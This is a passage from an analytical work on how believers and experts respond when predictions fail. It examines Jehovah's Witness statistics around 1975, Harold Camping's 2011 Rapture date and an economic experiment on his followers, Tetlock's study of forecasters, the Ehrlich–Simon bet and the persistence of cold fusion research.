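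Writers disagree about how far the society committed itself to 1975. Chryssides says that it published little about the year and that speakers at assemblies did most to raise hopes. Feuerbacher, in *1975 New Info*, a collection hostile to the society, lists plenty of printed encouragement and argues that some statements were definite, though he acknowledges the cautions. *The WTS and the End of the World*, from the critics' website Watchtower Documents, concedes that the society avoided explicit predictions in print but claims that virtually every Witness expected the end by 1975, which no one measured. Most of the printed statements could be defended as falling short of a prediction, but an ordinary member who read them all would have expected the end.

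Some members sold their houses to pay for full-time preaching. In May 1974 the society's monthly bulletin called this "a fine way to spend the short time remaining". The number of pioneers, who commit to a monthly quota of preaching hours, rose from 47,092 in 1966 to 130,225 in 1975.

The case is therefore an imperfect test of the five conditions. The people who had sold their houses were certainly committed, but the prediction was more specific in members' minds than in print. A disappointed member who reread the magazines in 1976 would have found no firm promise that the end would come in 1975.

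### The yearly figures

A "publisher" is a member who reports some preaching in a given month. The table gives the average monthly number of publishers for each of the movement's years, which end on 31 August, so the 1975 figures stop just before the 6,000 years ran out. Most of the figures come from JWfacts' *Worldwide Watchtower Statistics*, which a critic of the movement compiled. Its baptism counts for 1976 to 1978 are lower than the society's own, so the table uses the society's. The 1979 count is probably several thousand too low as well. The shortfall is baptisms minus the growth in publishers, a rough measure of how many people died, left or stopped preaching.

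| Year | Average publishers | Change | Baptisms | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1,058,675 | +24,407 | 58,904 | 34,497 |
| 1967 | 1,094,280 | +35,605 | 74,981 | 39,376 |
| 1968 | 1,155,826 | +61,546 | 82,842 | 21,296 |
| 1969 | 1,256,784 | +100,958 | 120,905 | 19,947 |
| 1970 | 1,384,782 | +127,998 | 164,193 | 36,195 |
| 1971 | 1,510,245 | +125,463 | 149,808 | 24,345 |
| 1972 | 1,596,442 | +86,197 | 163,123 | 76,926 |
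| 1973 | 1,656,673 | +60,231 | 193,990 | 133,759 |
| 1974 | 1,880,713 | +224,040 | 297,872 | 73,832 |
| 1975 | 2,062,449 | +181,736 | 295,073 | 113,337 |
| 1976 | 2,138,537 | +76,088 | 196,656 | 120,568 |
| 1977 | 2,117,194 | −21,343 | 124,459 | 145,802 |
| 1978 | 2,086,698 | −30,496 | 95,052 | 125,548 |
| 1979 | 2,097,070 | +10,372 | 106,102 | 95,730 |
| 1980 | 2,175,403 | +78,333 | 113,779 | 35,446 |
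| 1981 | 2,247,486 | +72,083 | 119,836 | 47,753 |
| 1982 | 2,342,634 | +95,148 | 138,540 | 43,392 |
| 1983 | 2,501,722 | +159,088 | 161,896 | 2,808 |
| 1984 | 2,680,274 | +178,552 | 179,421 | 869 |
| 1985 | 2,865,183 | +184,909 | 189,800 | 4,891 |

Between 1966 and 1975 the number of publishers almost doubled, growing by 7.7 per cent a year, compared with 3.5 per cent in the four years before. The number kept rising in the first year after the predicted date, then fell by 51,839, or 2.4 per cent, between 1976 and 1978. By 1980 it had passed its 1976 level.

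The expectation seems to have brought in more people than its failure drove away. If the movement had kept growing at its early-1960s rate, it would have had about 1.6 million publishers in 1978. Even at its low point it had 30 per cent more than that. Some of the extra growth would have come without the expectation about 1975, because the society released a very successful textbook for home Bible study in 1968. Nobody can separate the two effects.

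Baptisms fell much further, by 68 per cent between 1974 and 1978, and did not pass their 1974 level until 1990. Preaching also fell, from an average of 197 hours per publisher in 1974 to 147 in 1978, which bears more directly on Festinger's prediction. The yearly totals show no surge of recruiting after the failure, though they could not reveal one that lasted only a few days, as at Oak Park.

Much of the first drop in preaching came from the pioneers. The Watch Tower Society's *1977 Yearbook of Jehovah's Witnesses* records about 16,000 fewer pioneers and 23 million fewer hours of preaching than the year before. At roughly 100 hours a month each, the figure given in the *1976 Yearbook*, the missing pioneers would account for 19 million of those hours. The society lowered the quotas, explaining that economic pressure had forced many pioneers to stop. That may well be true, but a person who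 had given up a job to preach until 1975 would naturally be short of money in 1976.

The number of publishers stopped growing mainly because fewer people joined. It rose by 182,000 in 1975 and fell by 21,000 in 1977, a swing of 203,000. Between those years, yearly baptisms dropped by 171,000, while the shortfall (baptisms minus the growth in publishers) rose by only 32,000. The later recovery came from a smaller shortfall, which shrank from 146,000 in 1977 to 35,000 in 1980, even though the movement baptized fewer people in 1980. Either fewer members were dropping out or some of those who had stopped preaching were starting again.

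The shortfall is a crude measure of departures because newcomers often start preaching before they are baptized. It understates departures when many people are joining and overstates them when few are. By 1984 it was below a thousand, which is far too low for a movement of 2.7 million, since deaths alone must have been many times higher. Correcting for this would strengthen the conclusion about the decline and weaken the one about the recovery.

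### Who left?

The shortfalls for 1976 to 1978 add up to about 392,000 people, of whom perhaps 60,000 had died. The movement had baptized 593,000 people in 1974 and 1975. The whole loss could have come from these recent converts, some of whom presumably joined because of the date and left when it passed, while long-standing members hardly wavered. But the totals would be the same if all the converts had stayed and about a quarter of the older members had disappeared. The composition effect could therefore have hidden a large change in members' convictions, or produced the appearance of one.

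Few of the missing Witnesses seem to have left formally. Congregations expelled 29,893 people in 1978, equal to about a quarter of that year's shortfall, many of them probably for conduct rather than doubt. Most of the others apparently stopped handing in reports but may still have believed. Attendance at the Memorial rose from 4.93 million in 1975 to 5.11 million in 1977 and barely dipped in 1978. But those crowds included relatives and curious visitors, so attendance is no better than the reports as a count of believers.

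Critics have also read too much into the figures. A former member named Cetnar noted in Christianity Today's *Jehovah’s Witnesses Are Killer Cult Says Defector* that the yearbooks listed twice as many baptisms as active Witnesses, and concluded that ex-Witnesses outnumbered present ones. That conclusion counts everyone who died in the faith as having left it.

A world total also combines countries that were moving in opposite directions. The Watch Tower Society's *Two Million Evangelizers World Wide!* (1975) put baptisms in the United States at 81,588 in the best year. In 1977 there were fewer than 28,000. The Society's *Theocratic News* (1977) reported that the number of publishers in Italy was still growing that year. Spain and Portugal had only recently begun to tolerate the Witnesses. Italy, Spain, Portugal and Japan supplied about a third of the baptisms at the movement's northern conventions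 in 1978, so the decline would look deeper without them.

Richard Singelenberg avoided that problem in 1989 by studying one country, the Netherlands. According to Kelly, he found that the failed prophecy harmed recruiting there. The society's convention figures for 1978 are consistent with this. In Rotterdam, 35,361 people attended and 122 were baptized, or 3.5 per thousand. The rate across all the conventions was 10.5 per thousand, and in Lisbon it was 30.

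Singelenberg's title includes the phrase "It separated the wheat from the chaff", which recalls Jensen's sheep and goats. Those who stay would like to believe that those who left were the chaff, and only the people who left could confirm it.

Dawson cited both Zygmunt and Singelenberg when he concluded that the Witnesses had survived "quite well". His conclusion is compatible with Kelly's reading, because a movement of two million can lose much of its zeal for recruiting without endangering its survival.

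### Why the movement recovered

The leaders' explanations changed over five years. In July 1976 *The Watchtower* told anyone disappointed that "his own understanding was based on wrong premises" and that God's word had not failed him. The Watch Tower Society's *Branch Letter* (1978), which went to American members, admitted to a monthly average of 14,270 fewer active publishers. It suggested materialism, anxiety, old age and neglect of Bible reading as possible causes, and did not mention 1975. *The Watchtower* did not concede until March 1980 that the people who needed to adjust their views included those who had published the information that raised the hopes.

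The following year's report, the Watch Tower Society's *1981 Yearbook of Jehovah's Witnesses* (1981), described "steady progress" from 1974 to 1980. The number of publishers grew by 16 per cent over that period, but starting the count in 1974 obscured growth of less than 2 per cent from 1976 to 1980.

Blaming members probably protected the leaders' authority among those who stayed, since a member who thinks he misread the magazine can keep trusting it. But the blame may also have driven people away, especially those who had sold houses with the society's approval. The 1980 admission could not have started the recovery, which had begun by 1979.

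The doctrine helped because little of it depended on 1975. The Witnesses still taught that the generation alive in 1914 would live to see the end, which kept the end close without setting a date. Chryssides argues in *How Prophecy Succeeds* that the movement treats prophecy more as a guide to God's plan than as a way to predict events, and it never set a replacement for 1975. Holden writes in *Returning to Eden* that pictures of the paradise to come do much to sustain membership, and their appeal doesn't depend on a date.

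Members also had strong ties to one another. Congregations held five meetings a week, and a Witness who stopped believing risked losing most of his friends. If the congregation expelled him, other members, often including relatives outside his household, would shun him. He could avoid this by quietly ceasing to preach, which may be why so many of the missing became inactive instead of resigning. In 1981 the society told members to shun anyone who formally resigned, as they did those who had been expelled, but by then the numbers had already recovered.

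Doctrine, friendships and the threat of shunning help to explain why the movement lost so few people, but not why growth resumed, since all three were already present when it was shrinking in 1977. Turnover is a simpler explanation. Once the people who had joined for the date or could not forgive its failure had left, they could not add to later losses, and every year brought in converts who had never expected anything of 1975. Between 1976 and 1985 the movement baptized about 1.4 million people, equal to half the publishers active in 1985.

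## Family Radio and 21 May 2011

Harold Camping, an 89-year-old radio preacher in Oakland, California, expected the Rapture, in which God would lift true Christians up to heaven, on 21 May 2011. In the last two weeks before that date, four economists measured how sure his followers were that it would happen. There is no such measurement for Jehovah's Witnesses before 1975, only yearly totals of how much they preached.

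### Camping's dates

Camping had made enough money in construction to work unpaid for Family Radio, the Christian network he co-founded in 1958. By 2011 the network had 164 stations and relays in the United States. Listeners phoned his program, *Open Forum*, with questions about the Bible. The sociologist Charles Sarno spent a year among Camping's followers. His *May 21st Movement* (2021) traces Camping's break with organized religion to May 1988, when Camping's church asked him to stop teaching Sunday school. Camping later taught that Satan had taken over all the churches, that true believers should leave them, and that the Great Tribulation had begun on 21 May 1988.

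Harold Camping's book *1994?* pointed to September of that year. When nothing happened, he proposed several later dates, ending with 31 March 1995. He then reminded believers of the question mark in the book's title, according to *Harold Camping and May 21, 2011* (Moreland 2014).

Camping expressed no doubt about 2011. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and read God's warning of rain in "seven days" as a second warning, about the end of the world. Another verse says that a day is like a thousand years, so he took the seven days to mean 7,000 years. Counting from the flood, and allowing for the lack of a year zero, which Miller and Russell had forgotten, he arrived at 2011. He got the date of 21 May by counting 722,500 days from the crucifixion. Camping predicted that earthquakes would open the graves at six in the evening in each time zone, and that those left behind would suffer for five months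 until God destroyed the world on 21 October.

Estimates of the campaign's size and cost vary widely. ABC News' *Harold Camping* (2011) reports more than 5,000 billboards, while *The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) gives 2,000 in over 40 countries. Sarno puts the cost of the billboards at $5 million or more. Patheos' *Harold Camping's end of the world ten years on we're still waiting* (2021) calls it a $100-million campaign, which is hard to reconcile with listener donations of $18.7 million in 2010 and $17.2 million in 2011.

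Sarno guesses that three to five thousand people gave the campaign much of their time and money. One of his calculations assumes that there were 18,700 donors, at $1,000 each, and that a quarter of believers donated. He arrives at 4,500 believers, but those assumptions imply about 75,000, so he must have meant that a quarter of the donors were believers. In the last months, about 200 people came to Camping's Sunday Bible meeting in Alameda, near Oakland. Fewer than a quarter of the paid staff at headquarters attended the meeting or accepted Camping's theology.

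Some followers gave up a great deal. The journalist Tom Bartlett got to know about a dozen of them before the date and wrote about them in Religion Dispatches' *A Year After the Non-Apocalypse*. An engineer in his twenties had resigned from a job he loved. Another engineer had spent most of his retirement savings, well over half a million dollars, on newspaper advertisements and a custom-painted camper van. A young musician had put his life on hold for four years. Sarno reports that Camping had advised people to pray and not to act rashly.

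### Five dollars now or five hundred in June

The economists would have learned little from a questionnaire about how sure these people were. Anyone can tick "certain" without giving anything up, and a believer surrounded by other believers has reasons to do so. Even quitting a job may partly be a way to impress them. The economists therefore wanted a private choice that would cost a person money if he professed the belief without holding it.

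Researchers offered people $5 at once or a larger sum in four weeks. Anyone who expected the Rapture on 21 May should have taken the $5, because money would be worthless by June, while those only going along with the group should have preferred to wait.

The economists recruited volunteers outside Camping's Bible meeting on 8 and 15 May, and outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco on 14 May. The Adventists, whose church grew out of the Millerite movement, also expect Christ's return but set no date. If they had demanded huge sums too, the likely explanation would have been that participants misunderstood the offer or doubted the researchers would pay.

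Each participant saw a page with fifty amounts from $1 to $500 and circled every amount he would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The smallest amount he circled was his cutoff. Coin tosses then decided whether his choice would count. If it did, a researcher drew one of fifty balls marked with the same amounts. If the amount drawn was at least his cutoff, the participant got a cheque for that amount, payable in four weeks. If it was lower, he got a cheque for $5 he could cash immediately.

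Economists call this the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. Its advantage is that nobody gains by exaggerating, because the cutoff decides which offers a person accepts but not how much those offers pay. Someone who would be happy with $20 but holds out for $100 will get only $5 if a $50 ball comes up.

The economists analyzed the choices of 23 Family Radio followers and 29 Adventists. The median Adventist wanted $7 to wait four weeks, and the average was about $20. One Family Radio follower would have waited for $200. The others preferred $5 at once to any later amount offered, up to $500.

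A short calculation turns these cutoffs into probabilities. For someone who doesn't mind risk, the two payments are equally attractive when

5 = d × p × V

where V is the cutoff, p is the probability that the world will still be here, and d is the discount for having to wait. The Adventists expected the world to carry on, so their median of $7 gives d = 5/7, or about 0.71. For a cutoff of $500, p comes out at 0.014, which means the believer was at least 98.6 per cent sure of the Rapture. Even the person who would have taken $200 was 96.5 per cent sure. A follower who was 90 per cent sure would have accepted $70.

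The result seems to settle that these people were sincere, though some may have had another reason to refuse the larger sums. During a broadcast in early May, a caller asked Camping whether he would resign if the date failed, and Camping replied that the caller was "challenging God". To a follower who took that to heart, circling $500 might have felt like betting against God. Refusing also cost fairly little. Someone who accepted any amount above $5 could expect about $79 if his choice counted, so at even odds that it would count, a refusal cost about $37 on average. Some followers may have given up that much to avoid admitting a doubt, even in private. But those who had already spent their savings or left their jobs had shown their sincerity at far greater cost.

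The economists also tested whether believers would become less certain if certainty cost them more money. They randomly gave some participants a 50 per cent chance that their choice would count and others a 6 per cent chance, which made refusing about eight times as expensive for the first group. The higher cost made no difference, but nearly everyone was already at the top of the scale, so the test could hardly have detected one. Augenblick and colleagues concede that a larger sample or larger prizes might have changed the result, but their ethics board would not allow larger prizes.

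They interpret the believers' certainty as a choice, similar to Pascal's wager. If only complete faith earns salvation, a person who already thinks the Rapture fairly likely has a reason to drop his remaining doubts. But the experiment measured how certain people were, not how they became certain, so it does not justify their claim that the finding "establishes the existence of a demand for beliefs". A follower who had simply found Camping's arithmetic convincing would also have refused $500.

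The small sample does little harm to the main comparison, because the gap between $7 and $500 is so large, but it matters more for claims about the whole movement. Even if about one in eight of the people they represent had doubts, a sample of 23 could contain no doubters. These 23 also represent only those who came to Camping's own meeting within two weeks of the predicted end. About half of the people who considered taking part declined after reading the consent form, and some believers thought it was too much like gambling. The study did not include the thousands of others who knew Camping only from the radio.

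### From May to October

Two hours after earthquakes were predicted to begin in the Pacific, the moderator of a believers' forum posted a 6,600-word essay that moved the predicted time of the Rapture to midnight in Jerusalem. Eight other posts endorsed it. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that nobody had allowed for daylight saving time. Augenblick and colleagues, who had an assistant code all 1,538 messages from the month before the date and the month after, describe members agreeing on one new time after another until Camping spoke on 23 May. Many members would admit being wrong about the date or about whether the judgment would be visible, but not about the judgment itself. However, people who had stopped believing had little reason to keep posting, so the messages overrepresent those who still believed.

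Camping, who said he was "flabbergasted", announced that judgment had come on 21 May after all, but invisibly. Melton called this kind of reinterpretation spiritualization. Camping's listeners helped him work out the details. Moreland transcribed 32 episodes of *Open Forum*, 19 from before the date and 13 from after it. One caller said that frightened unbelievers had shaken as if in an earthquake. Camping reasoned that because God had made man out of earth, the earth had quaked and the prophecy had been fulfilled.

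One caller, who had listened for 35 years and through two failed dates, said he was struggling to keep his faith in God, according to The Christian Post's *Harold Camping Hardcore Followers Await Oct 21 Doomsday Rapture Fulfillment*. When another asked how he could trust the October date, Camping answered, "I don't want anybody to trust me", and told him to trust the Bible.

Camping's timetable had given 21 October 2011 as the last day since 2005, although newspapers treated it as a new prediction. A believer could therefore accept that he had misunderstood May and still expect the world to end in October. He also had no reason to recruit anyone, because Camping had taught before May that nobody could be saved after 21 May. The Christian Science Monitor's *Doomsday date was miscalculated, says Harold Camping* reports that the network would stop its warnings and play Christian music and programs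 until the end. Festinger and his colleagues predicted more proselytizing after a failure, but in this case it almost stopped. This is only weak evidence against them, because Camping's doctrine had ruled out further recruiting before the prediction failed.

On 9 June Camping had a stroke that left him unable to teach for a year. Chris McCann, who led a Bible group near Philadelphia, took his place on the air and reaffirmed the timetable. Followers were still fairly sure about October, but less sure than they had been about May. One of them, a computer engineer in Silicon Valley, told Sarno that he would wait for Christ at work because he had a project deadline. Camping privately suggested that the end would come quietly, with everyone dying in their sleep.

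### The retraction and the network

In December 2011 McCann began pointing to a Jewish festival the following March, and Family Radio dropped his broadcasts. ABC News' *Harold Camping Admits Rapture Prediction 'A Mistake'* (2012) describes the statement Camping issued in March 2012, in which he apologized and returned to the traditional position that nobody can know the day or the hour. Like Miller, and unlike Dorothy Martin or Jensen, he admitted his error outright. In ten months he had gone from refusing to discuss failure to denouncing people who set dates, whom he privately called "spiritual gangsters". He still taught that the age of the churches was over, although that doctrine rested on the timetable he had just given up.

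Family Radio was deep in debt by the end of May 2011. Donations for the whole year were only 8 per cent lower than in 2010, but that total includes nearly five months of giving before 21 May. Sarno reports that audience and revenue fell significantly over the following years, and that the network survived by selling major radio stations and property and drastically cutting its operations. He does not say how many employees lost their jobs, but many of them had probably never believed the prediction, since few of the headquarters staff had. Camping died in December 2013, and by late 2018 his successor had apologized for the teaching about the churches and taken Camping's voice off the air.

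### The same people a year later

None of the larger data sets tracks the same people from before the prophecy failed to afterwards. The experiment was anonymous, so the economists could not contact their 23 believers again. Moreland heard different callers before and after the date, and people who left quietly did not phone in. Sarno began his fieldwork in June, after the prophecy had failed. Bartlett went back to the people he had met, but there were only about a dozen, and some stopped talking to him.

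Their reactions varied. The young engineer who had quit his job had told Bartlett before May that there was no chance of error. A year later he insisted he had never claimed to be certain, and he seemed surprised when Bartlett read him the transcript. A father of three apologized on Facebook in May to the friends he had tried to convert, then talked himself back into near-certainty as October approached. After October he decided he had been "part of a cult". The musician had lost much of his faith and had not opened his Bible for months.

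Bartlett had the impression that people who had risked less gave up more easily, while those who had risked almost everything looked for a new interpretation. Festinger would have expected this, but the musician, who Bartlett says "couldn't have been more committed", doesn't fit the pattern. He and the father of three show that someone can hold a belief sincerely, sacrifice a great deal for it, and still give it up within a year, though two cases are too few to show how often this happens.

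Attendance in Alameda suggests it was common. A man who used a nearby room estimated that about 25 adults still came on Sundays by October 2011, down from about 200 before May (The Christian Post, *Harold Camping Prayer Group Dwindles After Failed May 21 Doomsday Prediction*). The earlier crowds included some curious visitors, and some believers may have stayed at home without changing their minds. But if the estimate is roughly right, the gathering where the economists had found almost complete certainty in May had lost most of its attendees by October.

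Some followers kept believing. KUNC's *Doomsday Believers Cope With An Intact World* (2011) reports that Gary Vollmer, who had been absolutely certain two weeks before the date, was "unfazed" the day after it. A follower who had donated about $300,000 said ten years later that he had no regrets, according to Patheos, though this doesn't show that he still believed the prophecy. McCann and about 150 followers expected the end on 7 October 2015, exactly 1,600 days after 21 May 2011, and by 2021 he was teaching that Christ would return in 2033. In Alameda, 25 to 30 people were still meeting in about 2019. They thought the timetable was true and the end was near, but they set no more dates and spent their meetings listening to recordings Camping had made in the 1980s.

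## Experts and scientists whose forecasts failed

The psychologist Philip Tetlock questioned the same people before and after a failure, which the economists who tested Camping's followers could not do. His subjects were specialists on world politics who based their forecasts on evidence rather than revelation, and none had sold a house because of a forecast. He asked them how sure they were of their theories, waited to see whether their forecasts came true, and then asked again.

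### Tetlock's forecasters

In the 1980s Tetlock began recruiting people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, including journalists, economists, foreign policy specialists and intelligence analysts. Over about two decades, the 284 experts gave him 82,361 probability estimates. A typical question had three possible answers, such as whether a government would lose, keep or gain strength, and the expert divided ten points among them. The estimates therefore covered about 27,000 answered questions, on matters such as whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether Quebec would leave Canada.

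Tetlock published the results in 2005 in *Expert Political Judgment*. Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat a forecaster who gives every answer the same chance. They did worse than the simple rule of assuming that the recent past will continue. Reviewers often leave out that a group of Berkeley undergraduates did far worse than the experts.

Experts' style of thinking made a difference to their accuracy, but years of experience and forecasting within their own specialty made little. Using terms borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock found that "foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand ideas, forecast better than "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere.

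For some forecasts, Tetlock also asked experts how likely it was that their own understanding of, say, Soviet politics was correct. He then asked how likely each outcome would be if that understanding was right, and how likely it would be if the main rival view was right. By answering, the experts had said in advance how much a surprising outcome should change their minds.

### What their own odds required

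Suppose an expert is 70 per cent sure of theory A. She says an event is 90 per cent likely if A is true and 30 per cent likely if A is false. The event doesn't happen.

Imagine 100 experts in her position, each with a different theory, and suppose that 70 of the theories are true, as her confidence implies. The event fails to occur for 10 per cent of the true theories, which is 7 of them. It fails for 70 per cent of the 30 false ones, which is 21. Of the 28 failures, then, only 7 belong to true theories, or one in four. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

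belief in A after the failure = (0.70 × 0.10) ÷ (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.07 ÷ 0.28 = 0.25

Her confidence should fall from 70 per cent to 25. According to Collins, foxes whose forecasts had failed made about 59 per cent of the revision their own odds implied, and hedgehogs made 19 per cent. In this example, a typical fox would end at about 43 per cent and a typical hedgehog at 61, still thinking the theory more likely true than false. Experts whose forecasts had come true were much more willing to raise their confidence.

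In some of Tetlock's exercises, the hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. This is doubling down in the strict sense, a change within the same person, which Tetlock could measure because he had each expert's earlier answer. But the more consistent finding is that hedgehogs hardly changed their confidence, and if their average change was close to zero, chance alone would produce small increases in some exercises.

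That finding poses a different problem for Festinger's theory than the Seekers or the Montana sect do. The experts had made no irreversible sacrifice, answered in private, faced no mockery for a miss, and did not wait for the outcome among fellow believers. Most of the five conditions were missing, yet many experts still revised their beliefs far less than they should have. Refusing to revise a belief seems to require much less than Festinger and his colleagues supposed. The recruiting they predicted may require more, but Tetlock did not measure that.

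The experts had also made two errors that lessened the effect of a failed forecast. They rarely allowed for the chance that their theory was wrong when they made the forecast. The expert in the example should have put the event at 72 per cent (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.30), but most people in her position would have said about 90. Afterwards, many experts remembered giving what happened a higher probability than they had. Some of Jensen's followers, and the young engineer who had quit his job for Camping's date, likewise misremembered how certain they had been.

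### Belief-system defences

In 1985 few American specialists expected Mikhail Gorbachev to reform the Soviet Union as deeply as he did. Conservatives thought the system could not change, and liberals feared that Reagan's hard line was making it harsher. Tetlock recalls in Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock* that nobody came close to predicting what happened, yet nearly everybody felt that events had proved them right. Conservatives, for example, said American pressure had forced the change.

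Tetlock calls the reasons experts gave for not counting a failed forecast against their theory belief-system defences. He distinguished seven of them.

1. The conditions for the forecast never arose. An economist who predicted that rapid market reform would bring growth can say that the government never carried the reform out properly.
2. Something from outside intervened, such as a leader's sudden death, that the theory was never meant to cover.
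3. It almost happened. Some experts had expected the Communist Party still to be ruling the Soviet Union in 1993. They pointed to the attempted coup of August 1991, which they thought more competent plotters might have brought off.
4. The forecast was only off on timing. Quebec had not left Canada by the date in question, but it would.
5. Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, so a miss proves nothing.
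6. It was the right mistake to make. A person who overestimated Soviet strength could say that underestimating it would have been far more dangerous.
7. An unlikely thing happened, as unlikely things sometimes do.

Jensen and Chase used several of these in Montana, including the miscalculated date and the duty to warn. The experts could not use spiritualization, the claim that a prediction came true invisibly, because they had forecast observable events, such as whether the Communist Party would stay in power.

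Any of the seven may be true in a given case. The coup might well have succeeded, and a forecaster who says 90 per cent ought to be wrong one time in ten. But Bayes' rule already allows for such misses. The expert in the example kept 25 per cent of her confidence, rather than none, because her theory left a one-in-ten chance of a miss. If she now says that the event was only 60 per cent likely under her theory, she can keep 57 per cent, but she has changed her prediction after it failed, without any new evidence.

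Experts also applied the defences selectively. Collins notes that many asked for credit for a near miss, but almost none offered the same credit to a rival. In a 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, Tetlock found that experts readily agreed that history had almost taken another course when this would rescue a failed forecast, but rejected the idea when it would undermine their account of the past. Both tendencies were strongest in people who liked simple explanations and settled answers. In *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, the economist Bryan Caplan gives an example from a related 1999 paper, in which liberals were willing to believe that fairly small events could have made the Soviet Union a much better place.

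Tetlock also took the forecasters' defences into account in his scoring. He gave partial credit for near misses and adjusted for forecasters who had deliberately preferred one kind of error to another. These adjustments did not close the gap between hedgehogs and foxes. Some hedgehogs said that twenty years was too short and that the long run would prove them right, but they disagreed so much about the long run that only a few of them could be right.

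A later paper by Tetlock and co-workers, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, partly tested the excuse that a predicted event "almost happened". It scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997, some of which ran until 2022. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would move. The researchers then rescored the forecasts as though history had gone differently. The specialists' lead would have grown if Iran had built a bomb before 2022, but a nuclear war would have wiped it out. Counting near misses can therefore help or hurt a forecaster's score, depending on which ones are counted.

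The same paper recommends that rival schools agree on their bets beforehand, including how far each side will change its views if it loses, though the best-known bet between rival forecasters had no such clause.

### Paul Ehrlich and the price of tungsten

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who specialized in butterflies, opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) with the claim that "the battle to feed all of humanity is over". He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Cambodia and elsewhere probably killed a few million people that decade. But the world's death rate fell, and food production grew faster than population, largely because of irrigation, fertilizer and new kinds of wheat and rice. Ehrlich could hardly excuse his forecast by pointing to the new crops, because he had written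 that no crash program would prevent the starvation.

The economist Julian Simon thought that people respond to shortages by finding substitutes and new supplies, so that raw materials become cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he offered to bet on it, letting his opponent choose any raw material and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the metals cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay them the difference. If they cost less, Ehrlich's group would pay him.

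Over the decade the world's population grew by about 800 million, and the basket's real price fell by more than half. In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, used the prices of the same five metals from 1900 to 2007 to work out who would have won if the bet had started in other years. Ehrlich would have won most of the time, and by a wide margin. This casts doubt on the view of Simon's admirers that the cheque proved innovation beats scarcity. Emmett and Grabowski raise a similar doubt in *Better lucky than good*. They treat the bet as a short sale, in which Simon sold metals he did not own in the hope that they would get cheaper, and examine how much the result depended on the metals, amounts and period chosen.

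This weakens the popular story of the bet more than it helps Ehrlich, since he and his colleagues chose the metals and the decade. Alternative bets that start a year apart also share nine of their ten years, so the century holds only about ten separate decades, and a couple of long commodity booms could account for much of Ehrlich's lead. A ten-year bet on five metals seems to have been a poor test of either man's theory.

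Ehrlich's critics have put the most emphasis on his lost bet with Simon over metal prices, but the failure of his famine forecast was much stronger evidence against him. Bayes' rule shows the difference. Suppose someone in 1980 gave Ehrlich's view a 50 per cent chance of being right, and thought a rise in metal prices was 70 per cent likely if Ehrlich was right and 50 per cent likely if Simon was. After prices fell, they should still have given Ehrlich's view a 37.5 per cent chance. Now suppose the same person, again starting at 50 per cent, thought mass starvation in the 1970s was 90 per cent likely on Ehrlich's view and 1 per cent likely on the rival view. Its absence should have lowered their estimate to about 9 per cent. These odds are invented, but any reasonable ones would point the same way.

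Ehrlich did not revise his views much after either the failed forecasts or the lost bet. After the bet, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and reports, as he passes the tenth floor, that all is going well so far. In 2009 he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, reassessed it in an essay called *The Population Bomb Revisited*. They regretted including scenarios of the future, which they said readers had mistaken for predictions, and suggested that the book's most serious flaw was being "much too optimistic about the future". Their point about the scenarios is fair, since the book did say that none of them would come true as written, but the sentence about hundreds of millions starving was not in a scenario.

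In 2015 he told *The New York Times* that "timing to an ecologist is very, very different from timing to an average person". This is almost word for word the fourth defence on Tetlock's list. It has some merit, because a population can outgrow its resources long before it crashes, but it is less convincing from someone who had named the decade. He also said that his language would be even more apocalyptic if he were writing again, which makes him one of the clearer cases of an expert who doubled down. However, he had become more certain of the general danger, and no longer claimed that the famines forecast for the 1970s had happened.

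Julian Simon was also selective about tests. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered him a list of new bets, on matters such as global temperature and the amount of cropland per person. *Truth Serum* recounts that Simon refused all of them because they were not about human well-being. He compared himself to a man who predicts better performances at the next Olympics and is invited to bet on the state of the track instead. Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak later calculated that Ehrlich and Schneider would have come out ahead over the first ten years. Simon had a point, because people can be better fed even in a warmer world with less cropland per person. But he had willingly bet on the price of tungsten, which isn't a measure of human well-being either.

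### Cold fusion after 1989

On 23 March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had passed a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Deuterium collected inside a palladium electrode, and the cell gave off more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could explain. Their claim was a reported result and not a dated prophecy, but it implied a testable prediction that the same cell would give off the same heat in another laboratory.

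Within weeks, hundreds of groups tried to reproduce Fleischmann and Pons's cold fusion experiment. Some reported heat, but several of those soon withdrew their reports. Careful attempts at Caltech, MIT and the British laboratory at Harwell found nothing. Physicists also objected that ordinary deuterium fusion gives off about a trillion neutrons a second for every watt of heat, which would have killed anyone standing near the jar, and Fleischmann and Pons were unharmed. In November 1989 a panel advising the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence of a useful source of energy. An institute funded by the state of Utah closed in 1991.

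Most of the researchers went back to what they had been doing before March. They had joined late, invested a few weeks and risked little, so their departure is no better evidence of how committed people respond to failure than the departure of the hangers-on in East Lansing. The relevant evidence comes from the researchers who carried on, a few hundred at most.

The sociologist Bart Simon studied the scientists who kept working on cold fusion in *Undead Science* (2002). The title refers to a field that most scientists considered dead but in which people went on measuring, publishing and arguing. Simon did not think delusion explained their persistence. Those who stayed were mostly trained scientists doing recognizable laboratory work, and they got readings they could not explain away. They held their first international conference in 1990 and kept meeting every year or two. They later started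 a magazine, a society and their own journal, since most established journals would no longer take their papers.

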